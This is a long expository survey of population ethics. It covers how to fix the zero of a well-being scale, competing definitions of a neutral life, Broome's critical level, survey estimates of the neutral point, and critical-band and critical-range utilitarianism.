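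John Broome claimed in 2004 to derive a ratio scale of well-being from a scale with an arbitrary zero by specifying a level to call zero. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel objects that calling a temperature zero does not make it zero temperature. Water at 20°C is twice as far above freezing as water at 10°C, but its temperature is only about 1.04 times as high on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. Broome's scale likewise gives ratios of distances from a chosen level, not ratios of well-being. Nebel adds that Broome later suggested that the choice of zero is arbitrary, in which case a different choice would give different ratios and totals.

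Measurement theorists usually construct a ratio scale by extensive measurement, which begins with a way of combining things. If we lay two rods end to end, their combined length is the sum of their individual lengths. Zero is then fixed as the value of anything that adds nothing when combined with something else. Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, works out what this kind of measurement would imply for ranking outcomes, including outcomes with different populations.

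Measuring well-being in this way would require a natural method of combining lives. One proposal is to imagine a person living Ann's life and then Bob's, without remembering the first, and to treat the value of the sequence as the sum of the values of the two lives. A life has zero well-being if adding it to a sequence makes the sequence neither better nor worse. This implies that repeating a good life is always an improvement, however often the person has already lived it. It also implies that the order of the lives doesn't matter. But Nebel finds it worse to work for justice in one life and destroy that work in the next than to commit an injustice first and then repair it, even if the individual lives are equally good.

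Another proposal is to combine lives into populations and evaluate how good each population is. These values add up only if total utilitarianism is true, so its critics could not use this method. After considering several such proposals, Nebel leaves open whether there is a sum of well-being.

We can rank populations without answering this question. A total utilitarian who adds up distances above and below a neutral life gets a definite ranking, whether or not a neutral life has zero well-being in Nebel's sense. An anchored scale is a ratio scale of distances from neutrality, which is enough to apply the rule, but we cannot infer from it that one person is twice as well off as another.

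### How could anyone know which level is special?

Defenders of invariance can restate the condition without mentioning numbers by using a principle Nebel provides, automorphism invariance. An automorphism replaces each level of well-being with another while preserving every relation in the structure. If the structure contains only comparisons of levels and differences, raising every level by the same amount is an automorphism, and so is stretching all the differences by the same factor. Automorphism invariance requires a rule to give the same ranking before and after such a replacement, even though the replacement is a real change in people's lives. The principle excludes every fixed critical level in this structure, and critics can't dismiss it as confusing lives with numbers.

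The main argument for it is about knowledge. If everyone were better off by the same amount in every outcome, all comparisons between people and between outcomes would stay the same. If we can tell how well off someone is only through such comparisons, no evidence could show whether we are in that situation or the original one. But a rule with a special level may rank the outcomes differently in each, so we could not know which ranking is correct.

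Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion about physical quantities. They argue that if everything had twice its mass, nothing would be different, because only the relations between masses are real. Someone who takes this view of well-being can deny that raising everyone's well-being by the same amount would result in a different situation.

Special levels may also permit too much. Nebel shows that they offer a way around Arrow's theorem even without comparisons between people. A rule can assign each person a special level, count how many people are above their own level, and let one person's well-being settle ties. A rule could even choose an arbitrary utility function for each person and add up the results. Nebel calls this grotesque and compares it to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches. But if principles may single out levels that the structure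 of well-being does not distinguish, it is hard to say why they may not also choose arbitrary utility functions.

Marking only the neutral level does not clearly settle the matter, because if neutrality may count as ethically relevant, another level may too, such as that of an excellent life. Nebel calls this second step "oneing out". With it, as with the second norm that Blackorby and colleagues use, invariance rules out nothing. To stop at one level, a defender of invariance would have to show that no other level is ethically relevant, and Nebel is not optimistic about finding such an argument.

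We also have ethical reasons to think that other levels matter. As Nebel points out, some lives are wonderful and others are barely worth living, and ratios alone do not capture this difference. If we divide everyone's well-being by a large enough number, all the ratios stay the same, but every wonderful life becomes barely worth living, and this change may matter ethically.

Nebel sees no reason why the correct ranking must always be knowable, and expects some comparisons to come out the same wherever the special level lies. This is less reassuring for population ethics. The comparisons that strong Pareto settles do not depend on the special level, but they involve the same people in both outcomes. Under total and critical-level utilitarianism, raising or lowering everyone's well-being by a large enough fixed amount can reverse the ranking of any two populations of different sizes. Under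 these views, someone who knew nothing about where people stand relative to the special level could not rank any two such populations.

Nebel's better reply is that we may be able to learn about the special level from ethical judgements. Physicists can tell that some differences are undetectable because they know the laws of physics, but the laws of ethics are what is in dispute. According to Nebel, we can have reason to think one outcome better than another without knowing how well off everyone is. For example, most people are confident that adding a life of unrelieved torment makes an outcome worse. If a rule has a fixed critical level, this judgement implies that the level is higher than the well-being in such a life.

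Against the stronger conclusion, Nebel argues that two situations can differ even if nobody can tell them apart. We may be unable to rule out that an evil demon produces all our experiences, but a world with such a demon would still differ from one without it. Nebel concedes that a theory with no special levels is simpler, and preferable if all else is equal. This gives automorphism invariance some weight, but not enough to exclude a rule with strong independent support.

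### What identifies the level

Both sides accept that a rule with a fixed critical level must identify some level of well-being. They disagree about whether facts about well-being single out that level or the ethical principle does. Blackorby and colleagues use the norm of a neutral life, and whether a life is neutral depends on how good it is for the person living it. Nebel allows that the level may be special only because of a brute fact about which distributions of well-being are better than others, so lives at that level need not differ from other lives in any other special way.

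If facts about well-being do mark the neutral level, an automorphism must keep that level in place and can only rescale distances from it. Total utilitarianism then satisfies automorphism invariance, just as it passed the test on a ratio scale. A rule with a higher critical level does not satisfy it unless facts about well-being mark that level too.

Nebel's account suits critical-level utilitarianism, whose supporters already choose the critical level on ethical grounds, better than it suits total utilitarianism. A rule that adds distances from a special level is total utilitarianism only if lives at that level are neutral for the people who live them. If there is no fact about which lives are neutral, the rule can still rank populations, but nothing makes it total rather than critical-level utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism therefore depends on a fact that comparisons of levels and differences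 leave out, even if it does not require ratios of well-being.

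## What makes a life neutral

Giving a neutral life the number zero helps only if people can tell which lives are neutral. Parfit described a good life as better than nothing and a bad life as worse than nothing. In *Better than nothing*, Campbell Brown asks what "nothing" can mean here. If the ketchup has run out and someone calls vinegar on their chips better than nothing, "nothing" means plain chips. A dying patient who thinks another month would be worse than nothing is comparing a life that includes that month with a life that ends now. But a whole life has no earlier part that could serve as the baseline.

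A definition of a neutral life must meet two conditions to fix the zero of a utility scale. First, good lives must be better than neutral ones, and neutral lives better than bad ones. Second, all neutral lives must be equally good. Suppose two lives have utilities of 6 and 4 on a scale with an arbitrary zero. If a life at 2 is neutral, the first life is twice as far above neutrality as the second. If a life at 3 is also neutral, the first life is three times as far above neutrality as the second, and both cannot be true. Without the second condition, then, no single number can represent neutrality. That condition is contentious because it implies that the slightest improvement can turn a bad life into a good one, and some philosophers prefer a range of neutral levels.

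### Better than never existing

The most literal reading of Parfit's phrase compares a life with never having existed. On this reading, a life is good if it is better for the person than not existing, neutral if it is equally good, and bad if it is worse. This fits how people talk when they say they are glad to have been born.

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that it makes no sense to say that living is better or worse for a person than never living. If living were better for Ann, never living would have been worse for her, but then there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for. Blackorby and colleagues agree that nobody gains by coming into existence, because people who do not exist have no interests. Someone who survives a dangerous illness does gain, since both alternatives are lives and one is longer.

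The non-existence definition also merges the question of whether a life is bad with the question of whether coming into existence harmed the person, though the two seem distinct. Brown imagines Annabelle, who has a wretched life and resents her parents for conceiving her when they could have foreseen how bad it would be. One can hold that her life is bad and still deny that coming into existence harmed her, because she could not have had a better life by not being born. The definition rules this position out.

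Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, think that Broome's argument fails. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so they exist even when they do not obtain. If Ann exists, all three exist, and it can be true that living is better for her than never living. If she had never existed, one of the three would have been missing, so the relation would not have held. So it does not follow that never living would have been worse for her if she had never lived. Broome's argument needs the further principle that if one outcome is better for a person than another, the other would be worse for that person if it came about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept this principle only when the person exists in both outcomes.

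One might reply that an outcome can be better for Ann only if she is better off in it. *The benefits of coming into existence* (Bykvist 2007) argues that creating people can give them things that are good or bad for them, but cannot make them better or worse off than if they had never existed, since nothing has even neutral value for someone who doesn't exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz agree that people who don't exist have no level of well-being, and reject Melinda Roberts's proposal to assign them a level of zero. But they deny that "better for" always involves comparing two levels. On their account, an outcome is better for Ann if her guardian angel, who cares only about her interests, would prefer it.

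This account makes the comparison intelligible, but it does not locate the neutral level. The angel prefers that Ann exist if her well-being would be positive and that she not exist if it would be negative. Since non-existence has no level of well-being, the angel apparently has to know already which levels are positive, which is what the definition was supposed to settle. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge a similar risk of circularity in a related analysis, on which an outcome is better for Ann if one ought to prefer it for her sake. They reply that even a circular analysis can show how concepts are connected. But people must also be able to use an anchor to assign numbers.

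They are also sympathetic to the idea that one outcome can be better than another only if it would be better for someone who exists in at least one of them. On this view, adding a person whose life is slightly good, without affecting anyone else, never makes an outcome worse, because leaving that person out would be better for nobody. This rules out every critical level above neutrality.

### The balance of good and bad

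Many theories of well-being begin with a list of things that make a life better or worse. The simplest is hedonism, which holds that pleasure is the only good thing and pain the only bad thing. It seems natural to call a life good if it contains more good than bad, and neutral if the two are equal. This definition works for Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism, which subtracts total pain from total pleasure.

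Some hedonists think pain matters more than pleasure. Brown considers a theory on which each unit of pain counts double, so a life with $x$ units of pleasure and $y$ units of pain has the value $x - 2y$.

| Pleasure | Pain | Pleasure minus pain | Value if pain counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | +4 | −4 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first life contains more pleasure than pain and the second more pain than pleasure, so by the balance definition the first is good and the second is bad. But the first has the lower value, so a good life would be worse than a bad one.

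A defender can reply that the definition should weigh goodness against badness, not pleasure against pain. Twelve units of pleasure then contribute 12 units of good, eight units of pain contribute 16 units of bad, and the first life is bad, as it should be. Brown asks what it means for pleasure to be more good than pain is bad. It sounds like saying that a brick is more hard than a pillow is soft. Defining "the pleasure outweighs the pain" as "a life containing both is good overall" would be circular, because it uses the notion that needs defining.

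Comparing lives avoids the circularity. Two units of pleasure offset one unit of pain if adding both to a life leaves it exactly as good as before. But then a life whose pleasures and pains offset each other is as good as a life with neither, so the balance definition becomes a comparison with an empty life.

Other theories have no list of good and bad things. Suppose one life is better than another if it is rational to prefer the first. A person with many friends might rationally want more free time, and a person with no friends might want less. Free time is then neither good nor bad in general, so there are no goods and bads to weigh against each other. Brown notes that Ben Bradley, who writes on well-being and death, assumes that every theory of well-being weighs goods against bads. Brown finds this restriction arbitrary.

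### An empty life

One can compare a life with an empty one, which has no goods or bads, instead of weighing its goods against its bads. A person who is in a coma from beginning to end has such an empty life. A life is good if it is better than the empty life, bad if it is worse, and neutral if the two are equally good. Blackorby and colleagues use a similar standard, a life without any experiences. If pain counts double, a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worse than the empty life, so the definition correctly classes it as bad.

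Thomas Nagel held that experience itself is good, so a life can be worth living even if the bad things in it outweigh the good ones. On this view, an otherwise empty life would be good if it contained some experience, such as seeing a uniform field of grey. In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee argues against this view by asking how the value of life itself depends on a life's length.

If each year of life adds the same amount of value, an endless life of grey experience has infinite value, so it is better than any finite life, however wonderful. Suppose instead that every life gets the same fixed amount, regardless of length. Nagel's followers think a life of 73 years of mildly bad experience is worth living, so the fixed amount must outweigh all that badness. But then it would also outweigh the same total badness packed into one minute, and a one-minute life of suffering more than 38 million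 times as intense would be worth living.

A compromise is to let the value of life itself grow with length but approach a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 146 units and a life reaches half of it, 73 units, after 73 years. A 73-year life that is bad by just under 1 unit a year is then barely worth living. A one-year life gets about 1.97 units, so it would be worth living even if its suffering were almost twice as intense. The endless grey life is worth 146 units, slightly more than 73 years at just under 1 unit of good a year. Moving the halfway point makes one of these last two results less implausible and the other more so.

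Lee makes a strong case that life itself is not good, but dismisses the opposite view, that life itself is bad, without argument. That view underlies the main objection to using a coma as the anchor. Some hedonists may think that a life with no pleasure is bad even if it is painless. Brown gives a formula that has this implication:

$$x - \alpha d,$$

where $x$ is pleasure minus pain, $d$ is the length of the life and $\alpha$ is a positive cost for each year of existence. If $\alpha$ is 1, ten years in a coma have a value of −10 and fifty years have a value of −50. "An empty life" then does not pick out any one level.

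A defender of this formula could count mere existence, or the absence of pleasure, as one of the bad things in life, so that a coma is not empty. But then every life, however short, contains some of that bad thing, so no life is empty and the definition applies to nothing. The formula also has unattractive implications. Adding one year of pain at −5 lowers a life's value by 6, while adding twenty years at 0.5 lowers it by 10, so the painful year is the better addition. Still, the formula is a coherent theory of well-being, and someone who accepts it needs another way to define a neutral life.

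### The shape of a life over time

Blackorby and colleagues in 1997, and Broome in *Weighing Lives* in 2004, proposed definitions based on how a life's value changes as it goes on, which require neither a comparison with non-existence nor a list of goods and bads. The definitions rely on what Brown calls truncating a life. If Ann lives to 80, a truncation of her life could be one that is exactly like hers but ends at 40. Since both are lives, comparing them is no more puzzling than asking whether someone would gain by living longer.

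Brown classifies a life by comparing its truncations, which are versions of the life cut short at different points. The life is good if every longer truncation is better than every shorter one, because it is then never desirable for the life to end. It is bad if every longer truncation is worse, and neutral if all truncations are equally good.

A life of steadily easing pain gets worse throughout, though more and more slowly, because each year still lowers the value of the life up to that time. If three successive years contribute −3, −2 and −1, the truncations have values of −3, −5 and −6. Such a life may seem to be a counterexample, because it seems to improve and is still bad, but only if we confuse how things are going at a time with the value of the life up to that time.

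The definition also works for people who disagree about comas. Someone who thinks a life spent in a coma gets worse the longer it lasts should count it as bad, while someone who thinks the length makes no difference should count it as neutral. On the formula that subtracts 1 for each year lived, a life with exactly 1 unit of pleasure a year is neutral, because its value stays the same however long it lasts.

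Most lives have both good and bad periods, so the definition needs extending. One extension, suggested by Blackorby and colleagues, compares the value of the whole life with its initial value. Since a life of zero length is not a life, the initial value has to be a limit, the number that the values of ever shorter truncations approach. With $v(t)$ as the value of the truncation that ends at time $t$, a life that ends at time $T$ is good if

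$$v(T) > \lim_{t \to 0} v(t)$$

and bad if it is smaller. Very early in a life, nearly all of it still lies ahead, so asking whether the future is worth having is almost the same as asking whether the whole life is. The limit removes the remaining difference.

The other extension, which Broome suggested, takes an unchanging life as the standard. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral* (Bykvist 2007) draws a version of it from Broome's book, in which a person's life is neutral at a given time if continuing in the same way would be exactly as good for the person as stopping. A life is constantly neutral if it is neutral at every time. Any other life is good, neutral or bad depending on whether it is better than, as good as or worse than a constantly neutral one.

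These definitions do not require adding up how well a person is doing at each moment. In *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book, Cullity (2005) doubts that the value of a life is such a sum. Nelson Mandela was badly off in prison on Robben Island, but his life may have been better for him because he triumphed over that hardship. This case poses a difficulty for Broome's theory, which adds up well-being over time, but not for comparing truncations. A life that ends in prison can have a low value, and the later years can add more value than they would have without the hardship.

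### Why no temporal definition fits every theory

Suppose the value of Ann's life rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the value of Bob's life stays at 2. The first extension implies that Ann's life is good and Bob's is neutral, although Bob's is better. The second extension uses an unchanging life as the standard, but if a third person's life stays at 1, there are two unchanging lives with different values and no reason to choose one over the other. A theory might also allow no unchanging lives.

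Brown proves that every temporal definition runs into such difficulties if it must cover all logically possible theories of well-being. The proof assumes that exactly one number separates good lives from bad ones. It also assumes that the classification depends only on the values of lives and on which lives are truncations of which, and that it stays the same when values are rewritten from $u$ to $a + b\,u$.

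1. Imagine a theory on which, for every whole number, positive or negative, some life has that value from start to finish.
2. Add 1 to every value. The life at 0 is now at 1, the life at 1 is at 2, and so on, but the overall pattern is the same as before. Since only the pattern may matter, the lives at 0 and 1 must fall into the same class, and so must all the others.
3. They cannot all be neutral, because their values differ. They cannot all be good, because zero would then have to lie below every life, and there is no lowest one. For the same reason, they cannot all be bad.

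Brown excludes theories like this one by requiring what he calls convergence. As any two lives are cut shorter and shorter, their values must approach the same number. This requirement is plausible on its own, since two lives can differ enormously in value over 80 years but not by much over 80 seconds.

Convergence alone does not fix a unique zero. Suppose the possible lives rise steadily from 0 to final values of …, ¼, ½, 1, 2, 4, …, without end in either direction. Every life improves, so every life is good, and 0 or any negative number could serve as the zero. Brown allows that 0 is the obvious choice because it is the highest candidate. If this choice is acceptable, comparing final with initial values works for all convergent theories. If not, one can also require that at least one life is unchanging. Convergence and this second restriction together make the zero unique, and the two extensions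 then agree about every life.

The restriction excludes some real theories, such as average hedonism, which values a life by its average pleasure per year. Shortening a life of constant bliss or a life of constant mild pleasure leaves its average unchanged, so both lives would count as neutral, though the blissful one is far better. Brown finds average hedonism implausible anyway. If someone's life is very pleasant throughout but slightly less so in the second half, the theory implies that it would have been better for that person to die halfway through. It also implies that prolonging a miserable life would improve it if the added misery were milder than before.

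Other theories fail because they give weight to facts that are equally true of every truncation. A person may prefer not to have been conceived through a sexual assault, even if she never learns how she was conceived. Her preference does not weaken as the two lives she is comparing get shorter. One could answer that such a preference does not concern how her life goes for her, but Brown does not think this answer works for every such fact. Convergence also fails if John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig means that every human life is better than every pig's life. But Brown thinks Mill meant that humans are capable of higher pleasures, and a very short human life contains few of those.

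### Goodness and betterness

Broome's work gives a general reason to look for the zero in a comparison. In the 1993 essay, Broome argues that goodness is reducible to betterness, so anyone who knew which was better in every pair of things would know everything about goodness. Width cannot be fully reduced to comparisons in this way, because it has an absolute zero. "The Mississippi is wide" means roughly that it is wider than a typical river, but "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower.

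"It's a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. Broome uses the same kind of comparison to answer Nagel's question of whether it is terrible to die at 82. He says it is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, and that once we know all such comparisons, there is nothing more to discover about how bad it is.

Depending on the question, the relevant comparison for a life may be between the person continuing to live and dying now, or between a world in which the life is lived and one in which it is not. The second comparison is about which world is better, not which is better for the person, so Broome's objection to comparing existence with non-existence does not apply to it.

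An empty life seems to provide an absolute zero without any such comparison, because it contains no pleasure and no pain. Broome accepts that it has zero well-being in a natural sense, but uses an argument from G. E. Moore to show that this does not settle how good the life is. If a person were unconscious from birth to death, we could sensibly ask whether it would have been better if they had never lived, and plausibly answer yes. The question would make no sense if an empty life were neither good nor bad by definition.

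Broome concludes that ethics should be concerned with whether it is good that a life is lived, and that nobody should call a life "worth living" until that question is settled. In this usage, a life worth living is one above the critical level. Most population ethicists, including Blackorby and colleagues, use the phrase for lives above the neutral level. Anyone who sets zero at a life "just worth living" therefore needs to specify which of the two levels they mean.

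A scale can have a meaningful zero even if goodness is reduced to betterness. A life is unchanging if it would be equally good if it were longer or shorter, and a life is neutral if it is as good as an unchanging one. Both definitions use only comparisons between lives. Bykvist makes this point against Broome, who thought that the notion of a life that is good for a person was not especially useful.

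### Broome's second neutral level

Broome's *Weighing Lives* uses two neutral levels. As Cullity explains, the first is the level at which continuing to live is neither better nor worse for a person. Broome sets this level at zero, so a life spent constantly at it has zero lifetime well-being. The second, the neutral level for existence, is the same as the critical level. Broome places it above zero and ranks populations as critical-level utilitarianism does.

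Placing this level above zero avoids the repugnant conclusion, but Bykvist points out that Broome can't treat this as decisive, because Broome distrusts intuitions about very large numbers. Bykvist finds two other arguments in the book for a positive level.

The first argument considers a life spent constantly at zero. At every moment, continuing such a life is no better than dying, so it must be a very poor life, perhaps as bad as a lifelong coma. Broome finds it very plausible that it would be better if such a life never started. If so, zero is below the neutral level for existence.

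Bykvist asks in what way this life is bad. It cannot be bad for the person, because it is constantly neutral by hypothesis. Broome suggests elsewhere that a life in a coma is bad because it is meaningless. But if meaninglessness makes a life worse for the person, the life in a coma is below zero and provides no argument about lives at zero. If it does not, a welfarist cannot count it against the life. The welfarist must then judge the life in a coma equal to a life full of worthwhile projects whose rewards exactly balance their burdens, since well-being can be zero at every moment in both. Broome could answer that it would be better if neither life had started, whatever they contain. This is consistent, but it needs support from intuitions about the balanced life, which are much less clear than those about the coma.

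The second argument concerns longevity. Suppose four periods of life, each worth 1 unit, could go to one person or be split between two people who live one after the other. Total well-being is 4 either way. If the neutral level for existence is $v$, we subtract $v$ once for each person, so the one long life scores $4 - v$ and the two short lives score $4 - 2v$. If $v$ is 1, the scores are 3 and 2, so the long life is better. This seems to explain why parents should prolong the life of the child they have instead of having another.

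Bykvist thinks this intuition has other sources. The existing child would be worse off without the extra years, whereas nobody is worse off if the second child is never born, and parents have special duties to children who already exist. Broome's formula also applies when neither person exists yet, and neither consideration is present in that case. The formula also implies that prolonging the existing child's life is better only if $v$ is high enough. If the extra years are worth 5 units to that child and a new child would live at 80, $v$ must be above 75. With $v$ that high, creating a few miserable people can be better than creating a great many people at 70, which is an especially disturbing form of the sadistic conclusion.

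Bykvist recommends setting the critical level equal to the neutral level and accepting the repugnant conclusion. The objections weaken Broome's two arguments, but they do not show that the levels must coincide. Bykvist agrees with Broome that it is a substantive question whether adding a neutral life is neutral. Those who find the repugnant conclusion unacceptable, as Blackorby and colleagues do, have a reason to favor a positive critical level, and this reason does not depend on comas or longevity.

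### One level for everyone

Whether a definition identifies a single neutral level depends on the theory of well-being. In the table below, "balance" means equal amounts of pleasure and pain, and "shape over time" means a temporal definition. The table leaves out the non-existence definition, which depends on a view about non-existence rather than on what makes lives go well.

| What makes a life go well | Balance | Empty life | Shape over time |
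|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | One level | One level | One level |
| Pleasure minus twice the pain | Several levels | One level | One level |
| Pleasure minus pain, with a cost for each year | Several levels | Several levels | One level |
| Average pleasure minus pain per year | One level | One level | Several levels |
| Rational preferences between whole lives | Undefined | Undefined | One level if very short lives converge in value and some life is unchanging |

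An anchor also has to represent the same level for different people. An empty life is well suited to this because it contains nothing, whoever lives it. If one theory of well-being holds for everybody, it is natural to conclude that an empty life is equally good for everybody.

A temporal definition gives everyone the same neutral level if the value of very short lives converges across people as well as within each person's possible lives. Brown notes that his framework can use a weaker assumption, by comparing each life only with versions of it that end earlier. Each person's scale could then have its own zero, and treating Ann's zero as equal to Bob's would be a further judgement. The norm of Blackorby and colleagues expresses this judgement when utilities are only unit-comparable.

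The non-existence definition has more difficulty establishing that neutral lives are equally good for different people. Ann's guardian angel may be indifferent between non-existence and a life at some level of well-being for Ann, and Bob's may be likewise for Bob. But non-existence has no level of well-being, so we cannot infer from their indifference that the two lives are equally good.

For theories that add up the goods and bads in a life and count existence itself as neither, the simplest way to define the neutral level is by an empty life, one with no goods or bads. A temporal definition gives the same zero. The temporal definition is the better choice if mere existence lowers well-being, or if well-being depends on preferences between whole lives. Some theories fit none of the definitions. Someone who rejects comparisons with non-existence and whose theory gives weight to preferences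 about, for example, the circumstances of conception can look for another definition, treat neutrality as a basic notion that needs no definition, or give up rules that require a neutral level.

Brown concludes that population ethicists should be wary of discussing "good lives" without choosing a theory of well-being. An 80-year life with 60 more units of pleasure than pain has a utility of 60 under plain hedonism, but −20 under a theory that also subtracts 1 unit for each year of existence. Two total utilitarians who each hold one of these theories both set a neutral life at zero, yet they disagree about whether adding this life makes the world better.

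## Ranking populations when the neutral level is known only within a range

People who agree on what makes a life neutral still have to find out which lives are neutral. Researchers often measure well-being by asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and estimates of the neutral level on such scales run from 0.56 to 6.05. But total utilitarianism ranks many pairs of populations the same way at every level in that range. On another view, a range would remain even with better estimates, because there are several levels at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

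### Survey estimates

In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) collected eight estimates and converted four of them from a scale of 0 to 100.

| What respondents judged | Respondents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The point on a ladder at which life is worse than dying | 70 in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| The life satisfaction at which life is no longer worth living | 79 in the UK | 1.26 |
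| Time trade-offs between longer and better lives | 75 in the UK | 2.00 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably in the UK | 2.49 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| The balance point between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 in the UK | 5.30 |
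| The minimally acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably in the UK | 6.05 |

The mean of the eight estimates is 2.82, or 2.58 if larger samples count for more. Neither is a good best guess, because both fall between 2.54 and 5.30, where there are no estimates, and one survey supplies 3,600 of the 4,088 answers behind the weighted mean. Five of the estimates come from unpublished work, including the 2.00 that the UK Treasury's guidance cites. Dupret and Plant recommend citing all the estimates instead and showing how much a result depends on the neutral level.

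Much of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. Someone who is dissatisfied with life may still prefer it to death, so the point where dissatisfaction begins is higher than the point where death becomes preferable. The estimates of 5.30 and 1.26 come from the same 2023 pilot study, the Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, so the gap between them probably comes more from the questions than from differences between people. Dupret and Plant suggest that people may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy overall when their life satisfaction is about 2. People may also want to stay alive for their children's sake or because they fear dying, and neither reason shows that their lives are good for them. The highest estimate also comes from a question about staying alive, perhaps because "minimally acceptable" sets a higher standard than "better than death".

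Theory does not settle the number either. If well-being is life satisfaction, the natural choice is 5, where a person is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. But many people report less than 5, and extending their lives would then count as bad. With a neutral level of 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, since nobody can report less than 0. Dupret and Plant find that numbers in between avoid both problems but lack theoretical justification. They suggest that the neutral level may depend on the measure. A hedonist could set it at 5 on a happiness scale, while on a life-satisfaction scale it may be up to each person to decide.

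Suppose Ann puts neutrality at 2, Bob puts it at 5, and both report 7. If we shift their answers so that a neutral life is at zero for everyone, Ann is at 5 and Bob is at 2. This correction assumes that Ann and Bob mean the same level of well-being by "neutral" and only number it differently. The pilot study proposes this adjustment, among others, but the researchers concede that nobody can test whether respondents understand such questions the same way.

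The choice of neutral level can change policy. If a treatment gives someone 30 more years at 7, the gain is

$$30\,(7 - N),$$

where $N$ is the neutral level, leaving aside discounting and the grief that the treatment spares others. Dupret and Plant point out that the gain is 60 if neutrality is at 5 and 150 if it is at 2. At the highest and lowest survey estimates, it is 28.5 and 193.2. A high neutral level therefore favours improving lives over saving them, and a low one does the reverse.

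These surveys mostly concern continuing a life, which differs from creating one because someone who already exists has plans and relationships to lose. Only the question about saving people from non-existence is close to a question about creation. Its estimate is nearly the same as the one for saving people from dying, but it comes from a single survey that mixed several definitions of well-being. Even an exact figure for when life is worth continuing would not determine the critical level, which Broome, for example, places higher.

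### Rankings that hold across the range

The table compares 1,000 people at 7 with 1,500 people at 4, at 6 or at 6.8. These illustrative populations assume that all lives are equally long, that each life stays at one level, and that a point on the scale is worth the same for everyone and at every level. The table shows each population's total measured from the lowest survey estimate and from the highest. The last column gives the switching level, which is the neutral level at which a population would tie with the 1,000 people at 7.

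| Population | Total if neutrality is at 0.56 | Total if neutrality is at 6.05 | Switching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 7 | 6,440 | 950 | – |
| 1,500 at 4 | 5,160 | −3,075 | −2 |
| 1,500 at 6 | 8,160 | −75 | 4 |
| 1,500 at 6.8 | 9,360 | 1,125 | 6.4 |

The larger population has the greater total when the neutral level is below the switching level. For 1,000 people at 7 and 1,500 at 4, the switching level is −2. Every survey estimate is above that, so the 1,000 people rank higher. If the 1,500 people are at 6.8 instead, the switching level is 6.4, which is above every estimate, so they rank higher. If they are at 6, the switching level is 4, which lies inside the range, so the estimates don't settle the ranking. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the gap between two totals changes at a constant rate as the neutral level rises and can change sign only once.

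A total utilitarian choosing among these four populations would not need a better estimate of the neutral level, because the 1,500 people at 6.8 rank first at every level in the range. The 1,500 at 4 always rank last. The order of the other two is uncertain because it depends on which survey questions are the right ones. If the neutral level is where death becomes preferable, most estimates are below 2.6, and the 1,500 people at 6 rank above the 1,000 at 7. If it is where satisfaction turns into dissatisfaction, the 1,000 at 7 rank higher.

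Someone who can assign probabilities to the possible neutral levels can rank even this pair, because the expected difference between the totals depends only on the expected neutral level. If that level is 3, the 1,500 people at 6 have an expected total of 4,500 and the 1,000 people at 7 have an expected total of 4,000. But the surveys give little basis for such probabilities.

Unevenly spaced answers are a further source of error. In experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) found that people use such scales only mildly unevenly. But when they replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers, the direction of effects mostly held up while their relative sizes did not, and even modest unevenness substantially changed the implied trade-offs. Comparing populations of different sizes involves such a trade-off. The 1,500 people at 6.8 rank above the 1,000 at 7 only if the step from 6.8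 to 7 is less than a third of the distance from neutrality to 7. With even spacing and neutrality at 6.05, that step is about a fifth of the distance, so moderate unevenness at the top of the scale could reverse the ranking.

### Critical bands and critical ranges

So far, we have assumed that there is a single neutral level and that the difficulty is finding it. Broome instead describes the intuition that adding a person is often ethically neutral, and that this is true at more than one level of well-being.

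Strong Pareto allows only one level at which adding a person leaves an outcome exactly as good as before, so "neutral" cannot mean "equally good" for a whole range of levels. Supporters of the intuition therefore hold that adding Bob at, say, 1 or 3 gives an outcome that is incomparable with the original, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Raising Bob from 1 to 3 is then an improvement, even though both outcomes are incomparable with the one in which he does not exist.

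Two rules replace the single critical level with an interval. Both rank populations of equal size by total utility. When sizes differ, critical-band utilitarianism counts one outcome as at least as good as another if critical-level utilitarianism does so for every critical level in the interval. Critical-range utilitarianism instead requires the first outcome to be strictly better for every level in the interval.

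In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert and colleagues show that the two rules, which many writers had treated as the same, can differ at the ends of the interval. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 2, including both ends.

| Utility of the added person | Critical-band utilitarianism | Critical-range utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Worse | Worse |
| 0 | Worse | Incomparable |
| Between 0 and 2 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
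| 2 | Better | Incomparable |
| Above 2 | Better | Better |

A person at 2 contributes $2 - c$, where $c$ is the critical level. The enlarged population is therefore better for every $c$ in the interval except 2, where it is equally good. This is enough for it to count as better under the band rule but not under the range rule. If the interval excludes its endpoints, the two rules agree about every added person.

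The interval cannot have gaps. Suppose that adding Bob at 1 or at 3 gives an outcome incomparable with the original, but adding him at 2 gives a comparable one. If the outcome with Bob at 2 is at least as good as the original, the outcome with him at 3 is better than the original. If it is equally good or worse, the outcome with him at 1 is worse than the original. Either case contradicts the supposition. The interval has an upper and a lower limit if adding a sufficiently happy person makes an outcome better and adding a sufficiently miserable one makes it worse.

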